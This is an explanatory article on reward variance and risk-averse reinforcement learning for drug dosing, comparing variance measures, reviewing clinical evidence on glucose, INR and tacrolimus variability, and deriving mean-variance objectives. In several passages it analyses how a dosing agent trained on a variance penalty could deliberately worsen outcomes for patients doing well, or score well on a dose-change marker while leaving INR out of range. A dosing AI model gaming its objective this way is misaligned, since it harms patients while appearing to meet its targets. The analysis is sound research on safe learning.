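# Reward Variance and Safety in Reinforcement Learning for Drug Dosing

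## What is reward variance in drug dosing?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to maximize its total reward over time. Drug dosing fits this description fairly well. A clinician or a pump gives a dose, measures the response and chooses the next dose, often many times, and the right dose depends on the effects of earlier doses.

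An agent usually learns to do well on average. Reward variance measures how far individual results scatter around an average. In dosing, the total result can vary from patient to patient, and one patient's condition can vary during treatment. Papers use "variance" for both, and for a third quantity that concerns the researcher's data more than the patient.

### States, doses and rewards

Insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes is a convenient example. People with this disease produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycaemia), and too much drives it low (hypoglycaemia). *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019), which trained a dosing agent on simulated patients, defines high glucose as 10 mmol/L or above and low glucose as 3.9 mmol/L or below.

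The agent in the simulation observes the patient's state, which consists of the current glucose level and the carbohydrate the patient has eaten. Its action is to choose one of six insulin doses to inject after a meal. A policy specifies which dose to give in each state, or how likely each dose is. The next state depends on the current state, the dose, and chance. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, which assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Glucose and carbohydrate alone do not quite meet this assumption in a real patient, because insulin from earlier injections may still be active.

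The reward scores each glucose reading. With glucose, $bg$, in mmol/L, the formula is

$$r(bg) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{(bg-6)^2}{5} & \text{if } bg < 6 \\[2ex] -\dfrac{(bg-6)^2}{10} & \text{if } bg \ge 6 \end{cases}$$

The highest possible reward is 0, at exactly 6 mmol/L. Because the formula squares the distance from 6, it penalises large errors much more than small ones. The penalty for a low reading is twice that for a high reading at the same distance: 4 mmol/L scores −0.8 and 8 mmol/L scores −0.4. But glucose can rise much further above 6 than it can fall below it, so a reading of 2, deep in hypoglycaemia, oddly scores better (−3.2) than a reading of 14 (−6.4). The reward is a designer's choice, not a clinical measurement, so every variance computed from it depends on that choice.

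Dosing of other drugs can be framed in the same way. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* (Ribba, 2023) describes an agent for propofol, a general anaesthetic. The agent's state comes from the bispectral index, a monitor reading that tracks the depth of anaesthesia. Its action is to dose or not to dose, and its reward rises as the index nears the target. With one decision every five seconds, two minutes of anaesthesia allow more than 16 million schedules, too many to find the best by simulating each one.

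### From rewards to a return

A single good reading says little about a course of treatment, so the agent works with the return, the sum of the rewards:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the second reward counts for 90% of its value, the third for 81%, and so on.

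The same policy gives different returns from one run to the next because patients differ and outcomes depend partly on chance. Training therefore needs a way to summarize these returns in one score, and the standard choice is the mean, or expected return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk-neutral criterion because it does not account for the variance of the outcomes. They note that a policy can be optimal on this criterion and still perform poorly in some cases.

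### Three policies with the same average

Suppose a course of treatment has four glucose readings and rewards are not discounted. The three invented policies below all have a mean return of −6.4.

| Policy | Glucose readings (mmol/L) | Rewards | Mean return | Per-step reward variance | Return variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 for every patient | −1.6 each time | −6.4 | 0 | 0 |
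| B | 6, 6, 14, 6 for every patient | 0, 0, −6.4, 0 | −6.4 | 7.68 | 0 |
| C | Nine patients in ten: steady at about 9.2. One in ten: steady at about 14.4 | −1 each time, or −7 each time | −6.4 | 3.24 | 51.84 |

Policy A keeps every patient's readings somewhat too high, while policy B keeps every patient on target except for one bad reading. Policy C gives nine patients in ten a return of −4, better than they would get under A or B, and gives the tenth a return of −28. For simplicity, the example uses steady readings for C, though others could produce the same two returns. The three policies tie on the risk-neutral criterion, but only if all four readings count equally. At $\gamma = 0.9$, policy B does better, with −5.18 against −5.50 for the other two, only because its bad reading comes late.

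Return variance is the average squared distance between a patient's return and the mean return. Under policy C, nine patients in ten have returns 2.4 above the mean and one in ten has a return 21.6 below it, so the variance is 0.9 × 2.4² + 0.1 × 21.6² = 51.84. Under either A or B, every patient has the same return, so the variance is zero.

Per-step reward variance applies the same calculation to single rewards. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as "reward volatility". The calculation pools the rewards from every step of every course and averages their squared distances from the average reward. Policy B has an average reward of −1.6. Three of its rewards lie 1.6 above that and one lies 4.8 below, so its per-step reward variance is (3 × 1.6² + 4.8²) / 4 = 7.68.

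The two measures put B and C in opposite order. On return variance C is the risky policy and B is as steady as A; on per-step reward variance B is the worst of the three. A little algebra shows why. For four equally weighted steps,

$$\text{per-step variance} = \text{average variance within a course} + \frac{\text{return variance}}{4^2}$$

All of B's per-step variance lies within each patient's course, where good later readings offset bad earlier ones in the sum. All of C's lies between patients (51.84 / 16 = 3.24). By the formula, return variance can never exceed 16 times the per-step variance. Policy C reaches this limit, while policy B has a return variance of zero against a limit of 122.88. Bisi and colleagues prove the general version for discounted returns, in which $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ replaces 16. A policy with little per-step variance must therefore also have little return variance,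 but the reverse does not hold.

### Which of the two matters in dosing?

Researchers disagree about which of these should count as risk. Bisi and colleagues argue for per-step variance with examples from finance, where a bank that checks its positions daily cannot wait for the year's total, and a share price can move sharply during the day yet end where it began. Luo, Liu and colleagues object in *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) that per-step variance can be large even when nothing is uncertain. In their maze example, an agent follows a path on which every reward is fixed in advance. Raising the prize at the exit from 10 to 20 increases the per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4, although the path is just as predictable.

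Both arguments carry over to dosing. The third reading under policy B is an episode of high glucose that a doctor would want to know about, and a measure that comes out as zero misses it. But if a patient arrives at 14 mmol/L and the agent brings the level down to 6 and keeps it there, the readings 14, 6, 6, 6 have a per-step reward variance of 7.68, the same as policy B, because the calculation ignores order. If the patient stayed at 14 throughout, the variance would drop to zero, even though the return would fall from −6.4 to −25.6. Per-step variance therefore looks like a sensible measure of instability for a patient already near the target, but a misleading one while treatment is still correcting a bad starting level.

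The mean and variance of the return are hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. As Luo and colleagues note, multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the mean by that constant but the variance by its square. Halving every reward in the example halves policy C's mean return to −3.2 but cuts its return variance to a quarter, 12.96. A designer who weighs mean against variance may then choose a different policy, although nothing about the patients has changed. Return variance is still used. For example, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) starts from an objective that subtracts a multiple of it from the mean return.

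### Swings in glucose and noise in the estimate

Glucose can swing widely while reward variance stays low, because the reward is a curved function of glucose and different readings can earn the same score. A reading of 10 mmol/L scores −1.6, and so does a reading of about 3.17. A patient whose readings go 10, 3.17, 10, 3.17 has a return of −6.4 and a per-step reward variance of zero. If every patient follows the same course, the return variance is also zero. These figures all match those for policy A in the table, even though the patient's glucose swings repeatedly between the threshold for high glucose and outright hypoglycaemia.

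Equal changes in glucose can also produce different changes in reward. A move from 5 to 7 mmol/L shifts the reward by 0.1, while a move from 13 to 15 mmol/L shifts it by 3.2. Measuring how much glucose varies therefore requires the glucose readings themselves.

Estimator variance describes how much a researcher's estimate of a policy's value would change with another sample of patients. Suppose a researcher tries policy C on ten patients and averages their returns. The variance of that average is 51.84 / 10, or about 5.2. With a thousand patients it is about 0.05, although the policy's return variance is still 51.84. The ten-patient trial can also be badly misleading, because there is a 35% chance that none of the patients has the bad outcome expected in one patient in ten. The estimate is then −4, which makes C look clearly better than A.

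The problem grows when the estimate comes from records of patients who were dosed under a different policy. A common correction gives each recorded course of treatment a weight. For each decision in the course, the researcher divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) point out in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this product usually has high variance. If each ratio is 2, a course with four decisions gets a weight of 16, and one with twenty decisions gets a weight of more than a million. The estimate then depends mostly on a few records. This can happen even for policy A, under which every patient has the same return.

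"Variance reduction" in a reinforcement learning paper often means reducing noise of this kind. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes how subtracting a baseline from the return makes the estimate of how to adjust a policy less noisy. This helps the agent learn but does not make the policy safer for patients.

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found only two risk factors in medicine, both tied to reward variance. The paper's phrase "variance of reward over time" could mean per-step reward variance or the variance of accumulated reward, which is return variance. The per-step reading fits better because the paper's "variance" category refers to the immediate reward. The phrase cannot mean estimator variance, and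 it covers swings in glucose only to the extent that the reward reflects them.

### Chance and ignorance

Variance measures the size of a spread but not its cause, and the cause matters in practice for a dosing agent. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the patient's response, and more data does not remove it. Keramati and colleagues included it in their diabetes simulation by adding random noise to each insulin dose and delaying the injection by a random number of steps, up to five. However many of these injections an agent observes, it cannot predict whether the next one will be late, so it can only choose doses that do tolerably well either way.

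If nothing in the system is random, the return does not vary, so there is no variance to reduce. The same researchers also used a simulator of HIV treatment that was originally deterministic, so the policy with the best average return also had the least severe bad outcomes. They had to add noise to the drugs' efficacy before caution could make a difference.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more data can reduce it. In drug development, Ribba writes, it usually comes from having few patients, few tested dosing regimens and an incomplete understanding of what drives the response. He and his colleagues studied this with propofol. An agent with data from only a handful of patients under anaesthesia may be badly wrong about the next one. Data from more patients, or a measurement that explains why people respond differently, would correct it. García and Fernández make much the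 same distinction, calling the randomness of the system "inherent uncertainty" and inexact knowledge of a model's parameters "parameter uncertainty".

The boundary depends partly on what the agent can observe. If a late injection caused the tenth patient's return of −28 under policy C, the cause was chance, and the same thing could happen to any patient on the next course. But the simulated patients in the diabetes experiment also differ slightly in how their bodies respond to insulin, and real patients surely differ more. If the tenth patient responds unusually weakly, the agent could learn this from a few readings and raise the dose. The return variance is 51.84 either way, but the remedy for late injections is a more cautious policy, whereas a weak response calls for better information about the patient.

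### Why one patient may want more than a good average

Keramati and colleagues give the example of a knee replacement. A patient has the operation only once or twice in a lifetime, so they have reason to care about the range of possible results from a single operation rather than the average over hundreds.

A hospital that treats a thousand patients with policy C can expect a total return of −6,400, with a standard deviation of about 230, so the average describes the hospital's position well. But each patient gets either −4 or −28, never the average of −6.4. C may still be the right choice for some patients, since nine in ten do better under it than under A, and a well-informed patient might accept the risk. To make that decision, however, the patient needs to know about the one-in-ten chance of −28, which the mean return leaves out.

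Patients take insulin repeatedly, and whether good and bad courses even out over the years depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the result of each course is independent of the others, a patient who goes through ten courses can expect a total reward of about −64, and most patients will end up fairly close to that. If the bad result comes from the patient's own physiology and the policy never adapts, nine patients in ten will total −40 and the tenth will total −280, because that patient gets the bad result in every course.

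Return variance captures some of this, but crudely. García and Fernández object that it penalises unexpectedly good results as heavily as bad ones and can understate rare, severe events. For example, one policy might give nine patients in ten a return of −5.9 and the tenth −10.9, while another gives nine in ten −6.9 and the tenth −1.9. Both have a mean of −6.4 and a return variance of 2.25, although the exceptional patient does much worse than the rest under the first policy and much better under the second. Conditional value at risk, the average return over a given worst fraction of outcomes, distinguishes the two policies. Over the worst tenth, it is −10.9 for the first and −6.9 for the second.

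Zero variance does not guarantee safety either. Adding the same amount to every return leaves the variance unchanged, and Luo and colleagues include this property in their definition of a measure of variability. A policy that held every patient at 14.4 mmol/L would have zero return variance, but every patient would receive the return of −28 that one in ten receives under policy C.

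## Do swings in a drug's effect harm patients?

An agent that learns to limit variance usually gives up some average performance for steadiness. That helps patients only if swings themselves cause harm. Swings may instead hurt patients only by taking them to dangerous levels. In that case the agent should avoid dangerous levels, and steadiness is only a sign that treatment is going well.

Insulin, warfarin and tacrolimus are useful test cases because doctors follow one main number for each drug, and researchers have studied how much that number varies within a patient. This variation is closer to per-step reward variance than to return variance.

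### Insulin

Doctors have long judged diabetes treatment mainly by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. But *Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement* points out that two patients with the same HbA1c can have very different daily glucose patterns. One may stay near the target while the other swings between high and low glucose. Continuous glucose monitors, which take a reading every few minutes, show this difference.

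The usual measure of these swings is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the readings as a percentage of their mean:

$$CV = 100 \times \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by average glucose. The division matters because the standard deviation partly depends on that average, as *Glycemic Variability and Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Occupational Health* notes. A standard deviation of 3 mmol/L is a CV of 35% for a patient who averages 8.6 mmol/L, but only 21% for one who averages 14.3 mmol/L.

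The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), part of its standards of care for 2025, lists these goals, which it adapted from an international consensus:

| Measure | Most adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (3.9–10.0 mmol/L) | over 70% | over 50% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | under 4% | under 1% |
| Time below 3.0 mmol/L | under 1% | within the 1% above |
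| Time above 10.0 mmol/L | under 25% | under 50% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | under 5% | under 10% |
| Coefficient of variation | 36% or less | no separate goal |

The 2026 edition keeps the main goals for time in range and time below range, according to the review *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management* (2026). It also adds a figure for adjusting the goals to a patient's age, frailty and health, as Diabetes & Primary Care's *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (2025) reports.

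The CV has a lower standing than the other goals. The 2025 edition lists it in the table of monitoring measures, but the numbered recommendations set goals only for HbA1c, time in range and time below range. They include an instruction to weaken or change treatment if a patient spends too long below range, but no such instruction for a high CV.

The reason for the 36% limit also suggests that the harm comes from low glucose rather than from swings as such. *Clinical Characterization of Atypical Diabetes* explains that hypoglycaemia becomes more frequent above that limit. An HbA1c of 7%, the usual goal, corresponds to an average glucose of about 8.6 mmol/L. At a CV of 36%, the threshold for low glucose (3.9 mmol/L) is 1.5 standard deviations below that average. At a CV of 20%, it is 2.7 standard deviations below, so ordinary fluctuations reach it much less often.

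Variation therefore limits how far a doctor can safely lower average blood sugar, and lowering it can greatly benefit patients. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial randomly assigned people with type 1 diabetes to intensive treatment, which brought HbA1c to about 7%, or to standard treatment, which left it at about 9%. According to the American Diabetes Association, intensive treatment reduced the development and progression of eye, kidney and nerve damage by 50–76%.

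A high average glucose does not reliably protect a patient from lows when their glucose swings widely. *Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose* followed 64 young Ugandans with type 1 diabetes for about five weeks. Their glucose averaged 14.3 mmol/L, far too high, with an average CV of 44%. Yet 55% of them spent at least 4% of the time below 3.9 mmol/L, and 42% spent at least 1% below 3.0. Based on the group's averages, 3.9 was 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, about the same as for a patient who averages 8.6 with a CV of 33%. The study is small and descriptive, so it shows that wide swings and lows occur together at a high average, but not how much harm the swings caused.

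Swings in glucose may also do damage when they never reach a dangerous low. *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)*, a German-language guideline update, treats them as a contributing cause of damage to small and large blood vessels. In an opinion article, *Bridging the Continuous Glucose Monitoring decision gap*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) go further and complain that clinicians put avoiding hypoglycaemia ahead of stability. Testing their claim would require comparing steady with unsteady glucose at the same average, but the randomized trial above compared different average levels.

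### Low glucose can kill within hours

The brain depends on a constant supply of glucose, so severely low blood glucose can cause seizures, coma and death within hours. High glucose does most of its harm over years, by damaging blood vessels and nerves. An insulin overdose can therefore be much more dangerous than an underdose of the same size.

*The Landscape of Diabetic Kidney Disease in the United States* reports that in the ACCORD trial in type 2 diabetes, more patients died under a target HbA1c below 6% than under a target of 7.0–7.9%, so aiming for a very low average blood glucose can be dangerous. A later analysis linked severe hypoglycaemia to death in both groups. The hypoglycaemia may have caused some of these deaths, but frail patients may also be prone to both, so the link alone does not establish the cause.

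Some high-glucose conditions are also emergencies. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin causes acids to build up in the blood, and in a hyperosmolar crisis, very high glucose comes with severe dehydration. *Re-starting or initiating guideline-recommended hypoglycemic agents for patients admitted with hyperglycemic crisis* notes that both can kill without prompt treatment. An agent that withheld insulin to be sure of avoiding low glucose would be dangerous too.

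The glycaemia risk index puts rough numbers on the asymmetry. *Scale-up of the Diactive-1 mHealth program integrating tailored resistance training*, a trial protocol for young people with type 1 diabetes, gives the formula:

$$GRI = 3.0\,L_2 + 2.4\,L_1 + 1.6\,H_2 + 0.8\,H_1$$

Here $L_2$ is the percentage of time below 3.0 mmol/L, $L_1$ the percentage from 3.0 to 3.8, $H_2$ the percentage above 13.9, and $H_1$ the percentage from 10.1 to 13.9. An hour in the lowest band counts almost four times as much as an hour in the mildly high band, and nearly twice as much as an hour in the highest band. The reward in Keramati and colleagues' diabetes simulation instead penalises extreme highs more than deep lows.

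Measures of spread mostly don't capture this asymmetry. The readings 6, 6, 6, 2 have the same standard deviation as 6, 6, 6, 10. Their CVs differ, at 35% and 25%, but only because the low reading lowers the mean.

### Warfarin

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. They monitor its effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), which compares the time a patient's blood takes to clot with the normal time. A higher INR means slower clotting.

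Warfarin can quickly become dangerous when its effect is too weak or too strong. *Impact of Global Geographic Region on Time in Therapeutic Range*, an analysis of a large trial of blood thinners, explains that the risk of stroke increases below an INR of 1.8 and the risk of bleeding inside the skull rises sharply above 3.5. Those risks support the standard range of 2.0–3.0 for atrial fibrillation. The range that clinical guidelines recommend varies by condition and country. Chinese guidelines recommend 2.0–3.0 for atrial fibrillation and for clots in the lungs or deep veins, but 1.5–2.5 for heart valve disease, according to *Warfarin anticoagulation management during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

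Patients have an INR test only every few days or weeks, so researchers have to estimate the values in between. The Rosendaal method assumes that the INR moves in a straight line between tests. If it is 1.6 on one day and 2.4 twenty days later, the method estimates that it reached 2.0, the bottom of the range, on day ten, and counts half the period as time in range. *Effect of switching from acenocoumarol to phenprocoumon on time in therapeutic range*, a study of two drugs closely related to warfarin, treats spending 65% or more of the time in range as a favourable result.

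Whether a clinic reaches that figure can depend on how it calculates time in range. In *Variability in the Calculation of Time in Therapeutic Range*, Siddiqui, DeRemer and colleagues (2018) applied three methods to 21 weeks of warfarin records. They got 66% by counting the share of patients in range at a given time, 58% by Rosendaal's method, and 52% by the traditional count of tests in range.

For variation itself, the study of the two related drugs uses Fihn's formula:

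$$\text{INR variability} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{(INR_i - INR_{i-1})^2}{\Delta t_i}$$

The formula squares each change between neighbouring tests, divides the square by the number of days between them ($\Delta t_i$), and averages the results. Unlike per-step reward variance, it depends on the order of the readings. Six weekly readings of 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 have the same ordinary variance as 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, but Fihn's formula scores the second series five times as high. Both measures ignore the level, so under Fihn's formula a steady INR of 5 scores better than a needed rise from 1.5 to 2.5.

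The evidence that INR variation harms patients is harder to separate from the evidence on time in range. The Chinese study counts control as good only if time in range is at least 60% and INR variability is below 0.65. It bases the second condition on an earlier study that linked higher variability to clots and major bleeding. But a patient whose INR swings widely will often leave the range, and an infection, a new medicine or missed tablets can both destabilize the INR and raise the risk of harm.

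*Using highly variable warfarin dosing to identify patients at risk* also proposes using frequent dose changes to identify patients with poor INR control. This makes sense if doctors change the dose because the INR is unstable, but then the changes may be a response to the danger rather than its cause. An agent penalized for changing the dose might score well on this marker while leaving the INR out of range for longer.

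### Tacrolimus

Tacrolimus suppresses the immune system after a kidney transplant. Too little of the drug lets the body reject the new kidney, and too much can poison the kidney. Doctors monitor the trough level, the concentration in the blood just before the next dose. Transplant centres generally set their own targets, which are higher in the first months, when rejection is most likely. The trough level averaged 7.3 ng/mL in the 463 patients of *The predictive value of tacrolimus intrapatient variability and time in therapeutic range*.

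Researchers usually measure variation within a patient by the coefficient of variation (CV) of the trough levels, sometimes weighting each level by the time it covers. *The impact of tacrolimus variability on first year renal function* notes that studies differ in the formula, the period and the threshold for "high" variability. Typical values lie between 15% and 30%, according to the review *BK Polyomavirus Nephropathy in Kidney Transplantation*.

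The largest effect on graft failure appears in *Clinical significance of tacrolimus intra-patient variability on kidney transplant outcomes*, an observational study with 93 graft failures. Among patients whose immune systems were especially likely to attack the kidney, those with high variability lost their grafts at nearly three times the rate of those with steadier levels, after adjustment for other risk factors (hazard ratio 2.90, 95% confidence interval 1.42–5.95). Among low-risk patients, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). However, *Intrapatient Variability in Tacrolimus Trough Levels Over 2 Years* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) linked high variability to worse long-term outcomes in 1,143 low-risk patients.

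Other results are mixed. In the study of 463 patients, those with a CV below 25.6% had a lower risk of rejection in the first year (hazard ratio 0.59, confidence interval 0.35–0.98). The researchers chose that cut-off by how well it predicted rejection in the same patients, which tends to exaggerate an effect. *The importance of staying within range* compared 85 patients whose CV was at least 30% with 226 whose CV was lower. It found more rejection in the high-CV group but no significant difference in graft survival over five years. *Intrapatient Variability (IPV) and the Blood Concentration Normalized by the Dose*, which corrected each level for the dose, found no correlation between variability and kidney function or rejection.

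*Tacrolimus intra-patient variability is not associated with chronic active antibody mediated rejection* offers some evidence that variability is not simply a proxy for a low average drug level. Grafts lasted 13.3 years on average in patients whose coefficient of variation was 24% or less and 11.2 years in the rest. Splitting the same patients by average level made almost no difference (12.7 against 12.2 years). However, variability was linked to graft survival only in patients who had chronic active antibody-mediated rejection, and it did not predict who would develop it.

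Missed doses are a more serious problem for the causal claim. The review of kidney transplantation names them as the main cause of high variability and cites a meta-analysis in which patients who did not take their medicine as prescribed had seven times the risk of graft failure. A single lapse can put a patient in the high-variability group even if the prescribed dose was right throughout. Trough levels of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, for example, have a CV of 33%, above the common 30% cut-off. An agent that raised the dose in response to the 2 could push the level too high once the patient resumed the tablets.

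The same review defines variability as fluctuation while the dose stays unchanged, so it comes from missed tablets, food, other medicines or illness such as diarrhoea rather than from the doctor's dosing decisions. Better dosing might still compensate for some of these causes, for example when a patient starts an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of tacrolimus. But a link between this variability and graft failure does not show that a steadier dosing policy would save kidneys.

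### Which penalties have clinical support?

A reward can discourage swings without any variance term. For readings at or above 6 mmol/L, the average of the reward in the diabetes simulation works out as

$$\text{average reward} = -\frac{(\text{mean glucose}-6)^2 + \text{glucose variance}}{10}$$

A patient whose glucose stays at 10 mmol/L receives an average reward of −1.6 per reading. A patient who alternates between 8 and 12 has the same mean glucose but an average reward of −2.0, because the glucose variance of 4 lowers the average reward by 0.4. Maximizing the plain average therefore already favors steady glucose. A further penalty on per-step reward variance would need evidence of harm that the reward leaves out to justify it.

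For insulin, good evidence supports a heavy penalty on time below range, and reasonable evidence supports keeping the coefficient of variation of glucose at or below 36% as a secondary goal, mainly because wide swings lead to low readings. A general penalty on reward variance is a poor substitute because it can also penalize the recovery from a high reading. For warfarin, the evidence supports a penalty on time outside the INR range, with more weight on extreme values. The evidence for an additional penalty on variation within the range is much weaker.

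The most direct evidence that variation predicts harm is for tacrolimus, but there is little sign that a dosing agent could prevent the harm by smoothing the drug's level. Keeping the trough level within the centre's target range is a better supported goal. A dosing system can still use high variability as a reason to alert the transplant team, who can ask about missed tablets and new medicines before anyone changes the dose.

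## How can an agent be trained to avoid widely spread or very bad outcomes?

A designer can write the danger of low glucose or a high INR into the reward. An agent that maximizes the mean return will still accept a small risk of a terrible course of treatment if the other courses improve enough to pay for it. To make the agent cautious about that risk, the designer has to change what it maximizes. A common choice is the mean return minus a multiple of the return variance:

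$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The parameter $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much mean return the agent gives up for a reduction in variance. Policy C, which gives nine patients in ten a return of −4 and the tenth −28, has a mean of −6.4 and a variance of 51.84, so it scores −6.4 − 51.84λ. A policy that held every patient at about 10.5 mmol/L would give everyone a return of −8 and score −8 at any λ. The scores are equal at λ = 1.6/51.84, or about 0.031. Above that value, the agent chooses the second policy, even though nine patients in ten do worse than under C.

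The threshold of 0.031 depends on the scale of the rewards and has no clinical basis. If the designer halved every reward, it would double to 0.062. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) lists some related scores, including one that penalizes the standard deviation instead of the variance. Policy C has a standard deviation of 7.2, so under that score the switch comes at a penalty of 0.22 per unit of standard deviation, whatever the scale of the rewards. Another option is to maximize the mean while keeping the variance below a limit.

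They also consider the Sharpe ratio, a popular measure in finance that divides the mean by the standard deviation. It would be a bad choice for the glucose reward, which is never above zero, because maximizing the ratio would favor a wider spread. A policy with a mean of −6.4 has a ratio of −6.4 if its standard deviation is 1, but −0.9 if its standard deviation is 7.2.

### Calculating return variance one step at a time

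To penalize return variance, the agent first needs to know it. Let $G$ be the return from the current state $s$, $r$ the next reward, and $G'$ the return from the following state, $s'$. Then $G = r + \gamma G'$, and squaring both sides gives

$$G^2 = r^2 + 2\gamma r G' + \gamma^2 G'^2$$

Now average over everything that can happen from $s$. Because this is a Markov decision process, the mean return from the next state, $V(s')$, can replace $G'$, and the mean squared return, $M(s')$, can replace $G'^2$:

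$$M(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r^2 + 2\gamma r V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')\right]$$

The variance is $M(s) - V(s)^2$. Sobel published formulas for the variance of discounted returns in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), and *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extended them to undiscounted tasks that end.

For example, suppose a patient's next reward is −1.6 and only one reading follows. That reading has a 90% chance of being on target, with a reward of 0, and a 10% chance of being at 2 mmol/L, with a reward of −3.2. Without discounting, the mean return is −1.6 − 0.32 = −1.92. The mean squared return is 2.56 + 1.024 + 1.024 = 4.608, with one number for each term of the formula. Subtracting 1.92² leaves a variance of 0.9216. Calculating the variance directly from the two possible returns, −1.6 and −4.8, gives the same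 answer.

The variance also has its own recursion. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) treats the squared prediction error as if it were a reward. The prediction error is the change in the agent's expected return after it sees one more step. In the example, this error is +0.32 if the patient stays on target and −2.88 if glucose falls, so the average squared error is again 0.9216. The variance of the return is therefore the expected total of these squared errors over the course of treatment, discounted by γ² at each step.

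### Why the best policy is hard to find

Finding the best policy is much harder than evaluating a given one with these formulas. When only the mean return counts, an agent can work backwards from the end of treatment, because the best dose in a state does not depend on how the patient got there. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) explain in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that this stops working when the score includes variance. An agent that has already collected unexpectedly high rewards may seek losses to bring the total back toward the average.

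A dosing agent trained to maximize mean return minus λ times the variance could learn to harm patients who are doing well. Suppose chance gives half the patients a return of 0 in the first half of treatment and the other half −4. In the second half of treatment, the agent can give each patient a good dose worth 0 or a bad dose worth −4. If everyone gets the good dose, the mean total return is −2 and the variance is 4. If only the patients who started well get the bad dose, everyone ends at −4 and the variance is zero. For any λ above 0.5, the second policy scores higher, although it makes half the patients worse off and none better off.

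Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. Their proof starts from an old puzzle, which is to determine whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a decision problem. With probability one half, the process ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through the list and chooses whether to add each number to its return or subtract it. The return has zero variance only if the additions and subtractions cancel, so any method for finding a zero-variance policy would also solve the puzzle.

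A limit on variance can make it best to choose the dose at random, which would be awkward to explain to a patient. In another of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0, while the other gives a reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If the limit is 0.5, a policy that always takes the same action must take the first. A policy that takes the second action a quarter of the time has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44, so it stays within the limit and does better on average.

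Researchers are still working on how to solve the problem exactly. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is motivated by the lack of an efficient approach for rewards that accumulate over a fixed number of steps. Most practical methods find a policy that small changes cannot improve, but it may not be the best policy overall.

### Improving a policy by small changes

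Tamar and colleagues use a policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine how likely each dose is in each state. These numbers are the policy's parameters, $\theta$. The agent maximizes the mean return minus a penalty that applies only when the variance exceeds a limit $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\big(\max\{0,\ \mathrm{Var}(G) - c\}\big)^2$$

After each simulated course of treatment, the algorithm does the following:

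1. It records the return $G$ and calculates $z$, the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the doses it just gave more likely.
2. It moves a running estimate of the mean return, $m$, a little toward $G$.
3. It moves a running estimate of the variance, $v$, a little toward $G^2 - m^2$.
4. It changes $\theta$ by a small step in the direction $z$, multiplied by $G - k(G^2 - 2mG)$. Here $k = 2\lambda\max\{0, v-c\}$, so the penalty is zero while the variance is within the limit.

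The multiplier in the last step comes from the gradients of the mean and the variance:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}[Gz], \qquad \nabla \mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2 z] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[Gz]$$

The last term multiplies two averages, and one course of treatment cannot give an unbiased estimate of their product. Luo and colleagues describe one solution, which is to run two separate sets of courses and estimate one average from each. Tamar and colleagues instead update $m$ and $v$ much faster than $\theta$, so the policy changes slowly enough for the two estimates to keep up.

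The multiplier is easier to understand after some rearranging. Since $G^2 - 2mG = (G-m)^2 - m^2$, and the $m^2$ part has no effect on average, each course in effect counts as

$$G - k(G-m)^2$$

The agent therefore makes doses more likely when they lead to a high return close to the average. With policy C's mean of −6.4 and k = 0.2, a return of −4 counts as about −5.2 and a return of −28 as about −121. But a perfect course, with a return of 0, counts as about −8.2, so the agent learns to prefer a course with a return of −4.

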